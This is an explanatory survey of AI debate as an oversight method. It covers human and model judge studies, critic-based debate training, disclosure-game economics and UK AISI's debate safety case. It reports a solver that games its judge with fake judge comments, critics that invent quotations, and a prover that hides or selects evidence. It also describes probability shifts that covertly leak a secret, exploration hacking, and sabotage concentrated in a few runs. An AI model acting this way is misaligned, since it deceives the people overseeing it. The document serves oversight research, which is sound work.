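Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used questions that are largely about existence. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, controlled nuclear fusion, operational quantum computers and images of black holes. For each one they wrote two opposed general stances, typically that people have achieved it or that they have not. They then wrote ten pairs of more specific statements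 to go with the two stances. The debaters argued over one of these pairs:

| Topic | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Supersonic aircraft | The US banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market | The US paid for exploratory research in the 1970s and then concluded that such flights were not viable |
| Controlled fusion | The Joint European Torus, an experimental reactor, produced a record 59 megajoules of fusion energy | The reactor never managed to generate plasma or sustain fusion |
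| Quantum computers | McKinsey expects 2,000 to 5,000 operational quantum computers by 2030 | McKinsey expects the first operational quantum computer by 2030 |

Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who wrote up to 100 words in each of three rounds. The researchers required each debater to argue in line with its general stance, because one defending a false statement might otherwise reinterpret it until the two sides agreed. Under this rule, one debater had to deny that anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, despite Concorde, and argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

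The researchers analyzed the judgments of 507 people, recruited online and told not to look anything up. Each person took part in one session, and about half began with the true general stance. Everyone chose between the two specific statements before and after the session and said how confident they were.

| Procedure | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.25% | 48.75% |
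| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on another subtopic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from ordinary debate and from the two kinds of vote are statistically significant. The smaller gain on a question from another subtopic could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that people applied what they had learned to related claims.

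In the ordinary debates, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. In consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy nevertheless raised average confidence from 57% to 73%, more than debate did.

Accuracy after debate was still modest, at 57.6%. With only 92 judges, the 95% range runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The difference of about nine points from the final accuracy after consultancy could also be due to chance. The improvement is the clearer result, though it partly reflects this group's low starting accuracy. Judges who held the false general stance improved the most, from 20% right to 44%, but were still wrong more than half the time.

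More confident verdicts were more often right. When people answered a question after reading a debate about it, the answers they gave with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time. These made up about 28% of the answers.

The researchers formed the voting groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate. Some gain is expected from arithmetic alone, since three judges who are each right 60% of the time and err independently will have a correct majority 64.8% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when most judges share a mistake, and groups in which most members had begun with the false stance were right only 41.7% of the time. When people instead discussed the debate in a chat room, their accuracy stayed at about 62% while their confidence rose further.

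### What the statements leave open

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA, and no expert in the subjects checked them. Some are arguable. The true stance on bioprinting is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which depends on whether a printed piece of tissue counts as an organ. The true stance on quantum computers depends on what "operational" means. In the supersonic debate, the debater on the true side dated the American ban to 1973 and Concorde's first commercial service to 1976. By those dates, the ban began three years before there was any Concorde service for it to constrain. A judge who noticed this and chose the other statement would have been marked wrong.

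A larger problem is that the affirmative stance is true in all ten topics, so a debate that merely made people more willing to believe in new technology would have raised their scores. The debater on the true side could also cite a real example, such as Concorde, which its opponent had to explain away. The experiment is thus evidence that debate can help people reject a false denial that something exists. It does not show whether debate would help them reject a false general claim of existence, such as the claim that there are working perpetual motion machines, because none of the topics involved one.

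### Model judges on the same questions

The same study gave these debates to language models, with mixed results:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. The larger models could probably answer most of the questions from their training data, so a debate added little information and exposed them to a well-argued case for the wrong answer. People started at around 50% and had more to learn. The contrast in the paper's title therefore partly reflects whether the judges already had the facts.

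To create model judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed models to believe the false general stance. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13% to 8% after debate but rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after debate. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A model's score may mainly reflect which instruction it gave more weight. Rahman and colleagues had better results with a similar method. GPT-4o reached 78.5% accuracy after debate when it played people with the participants' backgrounds and beliefs, compared with 69.8% when it judged as itself.

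Panels of model judges tended to follow the majority. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6%. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up right answers less often (11.1%) and wrong ones more often (27.8%). The judges in the mixed panels also played people of different backgrounds, so the improvement may not come from using different models.

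### A critic that may agree

In Carro and colleagues' debates, one side always had to defend the false statement. Elasky and colleagues removed this requirement. In their version, a *proposer* solves a problem and argues for its solution, and a *critic* decides whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. The comparison condition has no critic, but the proposer still argues for its own answer rather than one the researchers assign.

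The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. The claim that a program is correct is a non-existence claim, because it means that no permitted input produces a wrong output. The critic can refute it by naming an input that does, and the judge can then work through that input.

The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to identifying right solutions and identifying wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also read a sample of the judges' explanations to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

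| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Judges that checked, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

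The first three gains are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. In these three pairings, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. If the verdicts are used as rewards, approving wrong solutions teaches a model to produce more of them. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant did not produce the same gain, so extra computation alone does not explain it.

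Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when shown only the solution. The judge must also check what the critic says instead of merely summarizing it. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often stopped checking once it saw a critique.

Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment cannot show which of them matters or whether either would be enough alone. The three successful pairings also had the more capable models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later post by the same researchers that adds results from mathematics, describes the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

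The later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement did as well as those who also read the rebuttals. In the three successful pairings, the short and full versions led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. One independent critique may therefore be enough to check a finished answer, and it takes less work than a full debate.

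### Training against a judge

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train AI systems. A procedure that helps a judge at first might stop working once training has given the debaters thousands of chances to learn what persuades that judge. An early attempt to train debaters, by Radhakrishnan in 2023, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first success, with models that learned by *self-play*, practicing against copies of themselves.

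In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied whether debate also makes the trained model better at its task. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how it is awarded. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is training in which another model's verdicts supply the reward.

The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems. It played both a solver, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge, a weaker model that did not change during training, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. In the comparison condition, there was no critic.

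Without a critic, the solver soon learned to manipulate the judge by adding fake comments from the judge or a critic to its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge approved more and more solutions while the share of right answers fell. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

The judge's verdicts reliably indicated the right answer for much longer with a critic. The solver's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model whose rewards came from the known answers. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, instead of dropping as it did without a critic. This is useful because developers who don't have the answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

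These results depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge was swayed by length. The researchers then penalized critiques over a set length, trying limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though the solver's accuracy held steady. A short critique can point to a wrong step or a counterexample but may not have room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect that without a restriction like this, training by debate will usually teach the critic to exploit the judge.

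The judge also limited what the critic could learn. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong, and the critic learned this only slowly. When they asked it to classify the solutions itself, it learned to do so accurately, so its difficulty was in convincing the judge.

Rebuttals had no measurable effect in Elasky and colleagues' tests, but they helped when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Adding a reply from the solver kept the judge reliable for longer and raised the solver's accuracy. The critic still invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, so better answers from the solver don't show that the debate has become honest.

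Wells and colleagues (2026) found the same split in a more extreme form. They trained a Qwen model on mathematics with a weaker judge, and the solver's accuracy rose. But the critic learned to attack correct solutions in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more of them. The solver could still improve because better solutions were more likely to be accepted, even though the judge rejected most solutions.

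Comparing the two studies, Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues had to weaken their model by cutting its reasoning short, because it could already solve most of its problems. This may have left the critic with few real errors to find and more to gain from inventing them. The limit on critiques in Kenton and colleagues' experiment is another likely reason for the difference. The speaking order cannot fully explain it, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment. The studies also used different models, problems and training methods, and nobody has yet changed these one at a time.

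### Mediation in place of debate

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) replaces competitive debate with collaboration. Two models that disagree try to identify the point their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the verdict.

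The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had disagreed and one of them was right:

| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Mediation | 62.1% |
| The better model of each pair, alone | 64.6% |

Mediation beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models and question sets. The average gain ranged from 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did better as independent consultants (about 57%) than with mediation (about 38%).

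After debate, the judge chose between the two answers no better than a coin toss would have. But always accepting the stronger model's answer would have beaten mediation too. The judge hardly took part in the mediation, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the two models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The mediation result therefore measures how often two models reach the truth when they try to agree.

Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest and follow their instructions. Because mediation is not zero-sum, two dishonest models would have no reason to expose each other. Mediation may be a good way to combine the knowledge of models a user already trusts, but testing whether models can be trusted is a different task.

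### Why the results differ

The judge's knowledge explains much of the difference between results. Debate worked well when the debaters had a text or facts that the judge lacked, as in the experiments with hidden stories and with people judging unfamiliar technology. It helped little when the judges were models that already knew the answers.

Whether debaters are assigned positions also matters. If one debater has to defend a falsehood, a judge who already knows the truth hears a new argument against it. A critic that is allowed to agree doesn't create this problem, which could be why Elasky and colleagues found gains even though the judge could see the whole problem and solution. Their consultant always defended its own answer, so their gains over it are also more convincing than gains over a consultant that has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

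Debate seems to help only judges above a certain level of ability. The smallest judges, such as Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, gained nothing from debate or did worse. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suggested in 2024 that debate can also fail when the judge is too similar to the debaters. Carro and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for Claude Sonnet 4's decline. But Claude Opus 4.5 gained 15.7 points when it judged the closely related Opus 4.6, so similarity alone does not prevent a gain.

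Other differences have no good explanation yet. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were about equally accurate before reading Carro and colleagues' debates, but afterwards one had lost six points and the other had gained six. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, judges did better with two independent arguments than with a debate between the same two models, which suggests that the exchange itself made judges do worse. Elasky and colleagues, however, found that further exchanges made no difference.

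Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not learn alongside the solver were no better than having no critic. They cite an experiment by Gould and colleagues (2026) that imitated training by generating many responses and keeping the most successful. In that experiment, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic added little.

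## What the models leave out of verification

The researchers who tested judges could score the verdicts because they already had the right answers. In the mathematical models, the oracle's replies count as right by definition. An engineer who opens document 412 at the end of a debate can see that it reports a failure of part P, but she has no right answer to check the report against, so she can't tell whether the part actually failed.

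### Accurate quotations from mistaken documents

A failure report can be wrong because the technician blamed the wrong part, someone altered it later, or it was forged. In all three cases, the answer to the leaf question "Does document 412 report a failure of part P?" is still yes.

The conference schedule that Zhang and colleagues use as their example has the same weakness. The organizer checks the system's answers against fixed records of when each speaker is free. If a speaker's flight has changed since someone made those records, the schedule can pass every check and still fail on the day.

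A thorough search makes the problem worse. Suppose part P has never failed, but each of the 1,000 documents has a 0.2% chance of wrongly reporting that it did. There is then an 86% chance that the archive contains at least one false report. An engineer who opens five documents at random has only about a 1% chance of finding one. A prover that has read the whole archive will find any false report in it and can offer that report as a witness.

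The two sides can continue the debate by treating the report's accuracy as a further claim. If part P failed, the stores department should have issued a replacement, so the engineer can look for the order. If one false report in 20 happens to have a matching order, the chance that the archive contains such a report is about 10%, instead of 86%.

This works only if errors in the two kinds of record are unrelated. If the technician who wrote the report also ordered the replacement, one mistake could have produced both records. The order is also a document, so at some point the engineer has to accept a record without checking it further.

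### "No such trial exists"

In the naming-and-challenging game, the players agree on a domain before they start. People who ask an AI system whether something exists often leave the domain open. Suppose a doctor asks whether any clinical trial of a certain drug has included pregnant women. The right answer may depend on where the system looks:

| Domain | What a search finds | Answer |
|---|---|---|
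| One country's trial registry | Nothing | No |
| All public registries | One trial, which closed before anyone enrolled | Depends on what "included" means |
| Every trial ever run, registered or not | No complete list to search | Unknown |

If the system searched only one registry and answered "no such trial exists", its search supports only the claim that the trial is not in that registry. Random checks cannot solve this problem, because the judge would have to draw them from a list of every trial ever run, and nobody has one.

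The doctor can get a testable answer by asking for a claim that states its domain, such as "as of today, this registry lists no such trial". A challenger can refute that by finding one such trial in the registry. The doctor then has to decide whether the registry covers enough trials for her purpose.

The two sides may also disagree about what counts as an instance. Suppose a registry lists a study in which all the women took the drug and there was no comparison group. One system calls this a trial, and the other says that a trial needs a comparison group. They agree on every fact about the study, so they have no shared leaf question that the doctor could settle by opening the record.

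In a 1950 essay, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished questions asked inside a framework from questions about the framework itself. A *framework*, in his sense, is a way of talking about some kind of thing, with rules for deciding what is true of it. "Is there a prime number greater than 100?" is a question inside the framework of arithmetic, and anyone who follows the rules can answer it. Whether to adopt the framework of numbers is a question about the framework. Carnap thought this was a practical choice with no true or false answer, and that people should make it by asking how useful the framework is.

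Once "trial" has been defined, whether the registry lists one is a question inside a framework. Whether the definition should include studies without a comparison group is a question about the framework, and the answer depends on what the doctor wants to know. Such a study might reveal a severe side effect, but it could not show how often the same problem occurs in women who do not take the drug. The debaters can explain this and let her choose the definition. They can also drop the word "trial" and ask whether the study had a comparison group, and they agree on the answer to that.

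The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that Carnap's distinction between the two kinds of question was not real. The distinction can still be useful in a debate even if it isn't sharp, because the judge only needs to notice when more evidence about the study would not help.

In a 2025 paper, the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers a hypothetical debate that explores every possible argument and counterargument, with human judges at the end of every branch. Even in such a debate, a debater could switch between two meanings of a word, as in the argument about the worn seal, and nobody may notice if each judge sees only the last question on one branch. Questioning copies of the debater can expose the switch, but prover-estimator debate does not include this step. UK AISI hopes researchers can combine the two methods.

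### When silence is evidence

When a challenger names no document, the engineer learns something, because the challenger would have gained by naming one. Economists study such inferences with *disclosure games*, in which one party has evidence that it can hide but not falsify, and another draws conclusions from what the first reveals.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxes of apples. Each box holds up to 100 apples, the buyers know that the seller knows the number, and the seller cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, the buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". Similarly, "at least six" must mean exactly six. A seller who expects buyers to reason like this does best to reveal the number.

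Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. The salesman will never make a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of the product's quality than the full data would, because he could reveal the full data instead. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if they are never too low, they are never too high either. The buyer therefore ends up with the same estimate as if she had seen all the data. Economists call this *unraveling*.

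The same reasoning applies to the archive only if the engineer knows that the challenger would have found any failure report there. In that case, a single challenger's silence would show that there is no such report, because the challenger gains by naming one. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts that would change their firm's share price. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) describes one of Dye's models, in which unraveling fails because the sender may have no evidence, and one with evidence can pretend to have none.

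The effect is easy to calculate for the apples. Suppose that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that some sellers do not know how many apples they have:

| Chance that the seller knows the number | Informed sellers who stay silent | Average number in an unlabeled box |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Only those with no apples | 0 |
| 90% | Those with 23 apples or fewer | About 24 |
| 50% | Those with 41 apples or fewer | About 41 |

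In the last row, sellers who don't know the number have 50 apples on average, and those who hide a low number have about 20. About 2.4 sellers don't know for each one who hides, so the average across both groups is about 41. A seller with 42 apples therefore gains by saying so, and a seller with 40 gains by pretending not to know.

AI systems that search can use the same excuse, because any search can miss things. If a prover says it found no failure report, it may have missed one or may be hiding one, and the engineer sees the same answer in both cases.

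Asking for a record of the search is of limited help, because the record may be incomplete. Jiang analyzes a hedge fund manager who shows investors the fund's weekly returns from a trial period. The manager cannot change the returns but can leave out the earliest weeks. The investors do not know when the period began, so they cannot rule out missing weeks, however long the record is. Jiang finds that managers sometimes include early losses they could have left out, because investors would draw a worse conclusion from a shorter record. By the same reasoning, a search log that includes some unflattering entries may still be incomplete.

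*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender who gathers information in secret and has a limited ability to misreport it. The receiver is as skeptical as possible and learns everything the sender has discovered. This result covers only what the sender discovered, so a system that never opened the boxes from 1998 has nothing from them to disclose.

### How much a failed search should change the judge's mind

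Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the archive contains a failure report. She knows from tests with planted reports that the challenger would find a real one 90% of the time, and the challenger does not name one.

Out of 1,000 archives like this, 500 contain a failure report, and the challenger misses it in 50 of them. It also names nothing in the 500 archives without one. So it is silent in 550 archives, of which 50 contain a report, and the chance that hers does is 50/550, or 9.1%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases:

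| Who names nothing | Chance of this if a report exists | Chance that a report exists after all |
|---|---|---|
| One challenger | 10% | 9.1% |
| Two challengers whose misses are independent | 1% | 1.0% |
| Two challengers, where the second would find half of what the first misses | 5% | 4.8% |
| A challenger and a copy with the same blind spots | 10% | 9.1% |
| A party that gains by concealing the report | 100% | 50% |

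A copy of the first challenger adds nothing if it misses exactly the same reports. A language model's output can vary somewhat between runs, so a second run may help a little. A different model, a keyword search or a person who knows the archive is more likely to find what the first challenger missed.

In the last row, the prover's goal is for the engineer to believe "none". It would keep quiet about document 412 whether or not the document existed, so its silence leaves her estimate unchanged. The apple seller's silence is informative because a seller with a full box wants buyers to know that it is full.

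The starting estimate also matters. If the engineer started out 90% sure that a report existed, because part P often fails in other machines, one challenger's silence would lower that only to 47%.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied whether competition between informed parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that if the person deciding is poorly informed or does not think strategically, competition is not generally enough, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize one of the paper's results as saying that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

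A zero-sum debate seems to meet this condition. If document 412 reports a failure, the challenger wants the engineer to know, and if no document does, the prover wants her to know that. But the prover has no document that proves that no failure was reported. Two systems from the same developer might also both prefer to keep some fact from her, and the condition then holds only if the reward for winning the debate outweighs that preference.

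Grossman suggests another approach for facts that a seller cannot prove at the time of sale. It is hard to verify how well a car is built, but easy to see later whether it breaks down. A seller can therefore offer a warranty against breakdowns, and buyers can draw conclusions if the seller refuses. Developers could similarly penalize a system in training whenever a document turns up that contradicts its earlier answer of "none". The penalty would work only for exceptions that someone eventually finds.

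### When the judge can check only one thing

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who must accept or reject a request from a speaker who always wants it accepted. The right decision depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener can check at most one of them. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rule that makes the listener's decision right as often as possible.

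Suppose that a supplier wants the engineer to approve a new part. The part has a score for strength and a score for durability, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she should approve it if they add up to at least 1. She has time for one test:

| Who chooses the test | Score needed for approval | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer, who always tests strength | 1/2 | 25% |
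| The supplier | 1/2 | 25% |
| The supplier | 2/3 | 16.7% |

If the supplier chooses the test, it will pick the one with the higher score, so the engineer should set a higher passing score. She then does better than if she had chosen the test herself, because she also learns that the other score is no higher. A debate judge who lets the prover choose the evidence can benefit in the same way if she allows for the selection.

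### Claims that are neither true nor false

The leaf questions in most models have only two answers. Zhang and colleagues limit their model to statements that are definitely true or false. But the firm's manual may not specify whether a seal "worn beyond tolerance" has failed, and engineers may have no settled practice for deciding.

*Game-theoretic semantics and partial specifications* (Kuusisto, 2020) extends the naming-and-challenging game to properties that some objects definitely have and others definitely lack, but that are undefined for the rest. If the game ends on an undefined question, neither player wins.

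Suppose that document 412 is a borderline case and the other 999 documents are clearly not failure reports. A prover claiming that one document reports a failure has two options. If it names document 412, nobody wins, and if it names any other document, it loses. Neither side has a winning strategy, so the claim is neither true nor false, and the same goes for the claim that no document reports a failure.

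Now suppose document 600 clearly reports a failure. The prover can name it and win, because one clear witness makes the existence claim true despite the borderline case. "None does" is true only if every document is clearly free of failure reports, so one borderline document is enough to keep it from being true.

Kuusisto also considers claims that refer to themselves. If a claim says only that it is itself true, the players keep returning to it and never reach a leaf question, so nobody wins.

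The rules of debate usually require the judge to pick a winner. She could also be allowed to answer "not settled" on leaf questions like the one about the worn seal. Kuusisto's logic includes an operator that expresses whether a statement is settled, so the debaters could argue about that too. The rules would have to penalize the side that caused the uncertainty. Otherwise, a debater about to lose could always make its claim vague enough for a draw.

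Another approach is to ask what share of engineers would call the worn seal a failure, as in the debate protocol for uncertain judgments. That question has a definite answer, such as 75%. The engineer learns from it how her colleagues use the word "failure", but she still has to decide whether to replace the seal.

### Judges who make the same mistake

Because the models treat human judgments as correct, a proof about debate can show only that debate reaches the verdict people would reach if they had time to judge everything, not that the verdict is true.

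UK AISI argues that debate gives nearly the same answers as a hypothetical complete debate, and that the complete debate usually gives true answers. The second claim depends on the judges. Their random mistakes should cancel out over many training examples, but systematic errors, which push many judges in the same direction, will not.

A majority vote of five engineers protects against isolated misreadings. But if all five learned from the same manual to record worn seals as routine maintenance, they will all give the same wrong answer, and adding more engineers trained on that manual will not help.

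Judges who see only a small part of an argument may also be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step. The judges could identify some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely, and combining them did not give a reliable verdict.

Developers can measure people's systematic errors in subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. UK AISI warns that the results may not carry over to other subjects, where researchers can look only for biases they already know about. It also does not know how low the error rate would need to be. It suggests giving judges better tools and letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Training will probably use a model that imitates human judges, so developers would also have to show that the imitation is accurate.

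UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of its argument to establish. This seems right, because a better debate protocol cannot correct a mistake that all the judges share.

### True answers that convey something else

Holland and colleagues study what a debate can convey besides the right verdict. In their example, a debater has to show, correctly, that a bridge is unsafe. It also aims to convince the judge that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can win honestly while choosing evidence that suggests poor maintenance.

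An existence claim gives the prover this kind of freedom whenever it has more than one witness. Suppose half of the 1,000 documents are maintenance records and half are design records, and 40 report a failure of part P. Applied to these documents, an example in Holland and colleagues' appendix allows two possibilities. Either 30 of the 40 are maintenance records and 10 are design records, or the reverse.

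A system that opens documents at random until it finds a failure report will name a maintenance record with probability 3/4 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. That record therefore gives the engineer some evidence about which case is true, although she asked only whether a report existed. A system whose goal is to make her blame maintenance can choose to search only maintenance records. It will always find a real failure report, and she may get the wrong idea about the cause even though every statement she checks is true.

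The challenger has no reason to correct the engineer, since it is arguing that there are no failure reports at all. She could remove the prover's choice of which report to name by requiring the lowest-numbered one. If the prover names document 412, it is also claiming that none of the first 411 documents reports a failure, and the challenger can refute this by naming one that does.

Economists have studied this freedom in general terms. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006), the true state of the world determines which statements the speaker can choose from, and the listener decides in advance which statements to find persuasive. *Selected Facts* finds that a speaker will not always reveal the strongest fact in its favor, so the listener has to consider that the speaker's case may be stronger than it appears. The engineer therefore cannot assume that the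 prover has shown her the most serious failure.

### Small shifts in stated probabilities

Holland and colleagues' main result is about the debate protocol for uncertain human judgments. In this protocol, the prover states a probability at each step and can shift it slightly without losing a dispute.

Suppose the prover knows a secret with two possible values. It adds a small amount Δ to every probability if the secret has one value and subtracts Δ if it has the other. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is the protocol's precision parameter, the prover's chance of winning against an honest challenger stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the agreed plan would really end in "yes". The information that the outcomes carry about the secret grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed share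 of the total information about the secret.

The leak is very slow in the protocol's simplest case, where *d* is 150 and Δ must be below 1/2,400, or 0.04 percentage points. If the true probability is 50% at every step, someone who knew this and saw only the outcomes would guess the secret correctly about 51% of the time after 1,000 steps. Reaching 95% would take about 3.9 million steps. The leak is therefore more worrying for a long automated debate than for one short enough for a person to read.

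As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the challenger object to a pattern over the last *W* steps as well as to a single number. If the prover's errors mostly go in the same direction, they show up in the average even when each is too small to dispute. With this rule, an honest prover still wins with probability at least 3/5 when its claim is true. A prover that shifts its numbers by 1/(*d*√*W*) or more wins with probability at most 1/150.

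A window of 256 steps is enough to catch shifts of 1/(16*d*), the upper limit on safe shifts for the prover under the old rule. Catching shifts half as large takes 1,024 steps. With a longer window, the judge has to check more steps and still misses smaller shifts.

The remedy also covers only shifts that keep the same direction. A prover could add Δ on odd-numbered steps and subtract it on even-numbered ones for one value of the secret, and do the opposite for the other. Its average error over any even number of steps would be zero, but someone who knew the scheme could still read the secret. Holland and colleagues say their guarantee applies to the strategy they studied and does not make the transcript confidential.

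The theorem also measures the information available to the judge, whether or not she notices it. It does not show that small shifts in probability would change what a person believes. The bridge example and the choice of witness are closer to the way people are usually misled, but neither the theorem nor the remedy covers them.

### From the game to a trained system

Most of the theorems about debate describe what happens if the debaters play well, but a developer needs to know what a particular trained system will do. UK AISI's paper sets out the missing steps as a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting.

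The setting is an AI company that uses a language-model agent for its own AI research. The agent works in a datacenter with no outside connection. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, it sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacenter. The company trains the agent through debate and continues the training while it is in use. To show that the agent is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

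| Claim | Evidence UK AISI describes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the system close to the best possible play | Proofs that efficient good players exist, and signs that further training brings little improvement | A way to show that the system has not avoided learning some successful strategies |
| A system that plays this well is wrong in at most a small share of cases, ε | Proofs about the debate rules, and tests of human judges | Evidence that the arguments are stable and that judges have few systematic errors |
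| The error rate stays below ε while the system is in use | Continued training on debates about its work | Evidence that the company updates the system often enough |
| An error rate of ε is too low to cause unacceptable harm | An estimate of how many bad actions serious harm would take | Assurance that bad actions cannot accumulate across separate runs |

UK AISI considers the lack of evidence for the first claim a major gap. A system might deliberately avoid a strategy during training so that training does not reinforce it, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. For instance, a challenger might never use certain good counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them. It could find every planted failure report in the engineer's tests and still not mention document 412. Her estimate that it finds 90% of reports would then be wrong for that document, the only one that matters.

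UK AISI suggests several ways to look for this, none of them yet reliable. One is to keep the prover fixed and continue training its opponent. If the prover's reward hardly drops, the opponent's strategy was probably already close to the best available. But this test works only if the extra training would find a much better strategy when one exists.

Training can also go wrong without any deliberate avoidance. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic learned to win by writing longer objections, until the researchers limited their length. When rewards stop rising, the players have settled into a way of playing, which may be a poor one.

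For the second claim, UK AISI relied on an early version of prover-estimator debate, which requires stable arguments. Its diagram leaves the evidence for stability blank. UK AISI suggests that this may limit the system's usefulness without making it unsafe, because the protocol gives no answer to a question without a stable argument. A denial that rests on a list of 1,000 documents is extremely unstable, so an engineer who asks whether any of them reports a failure might get no answer even if none does.

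The later protocol by Li and colleagues strengthens this part of the case because its guarantee holds for each question, but it covers the same class of stable problems and also treats human judgments as correct.

The fourth claim depends on how errors are spread across runs. Suppose that the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, that 0.1% of its actions are bad, and that sabotaging a research paper takes ten bad actions in one run. If bad actions occur independently, about one run in nine million will have enough of them. But an agent could deliberately take ten bad actions in one run out of every ten and none in the others, and its average error rate would still be 0.1%.

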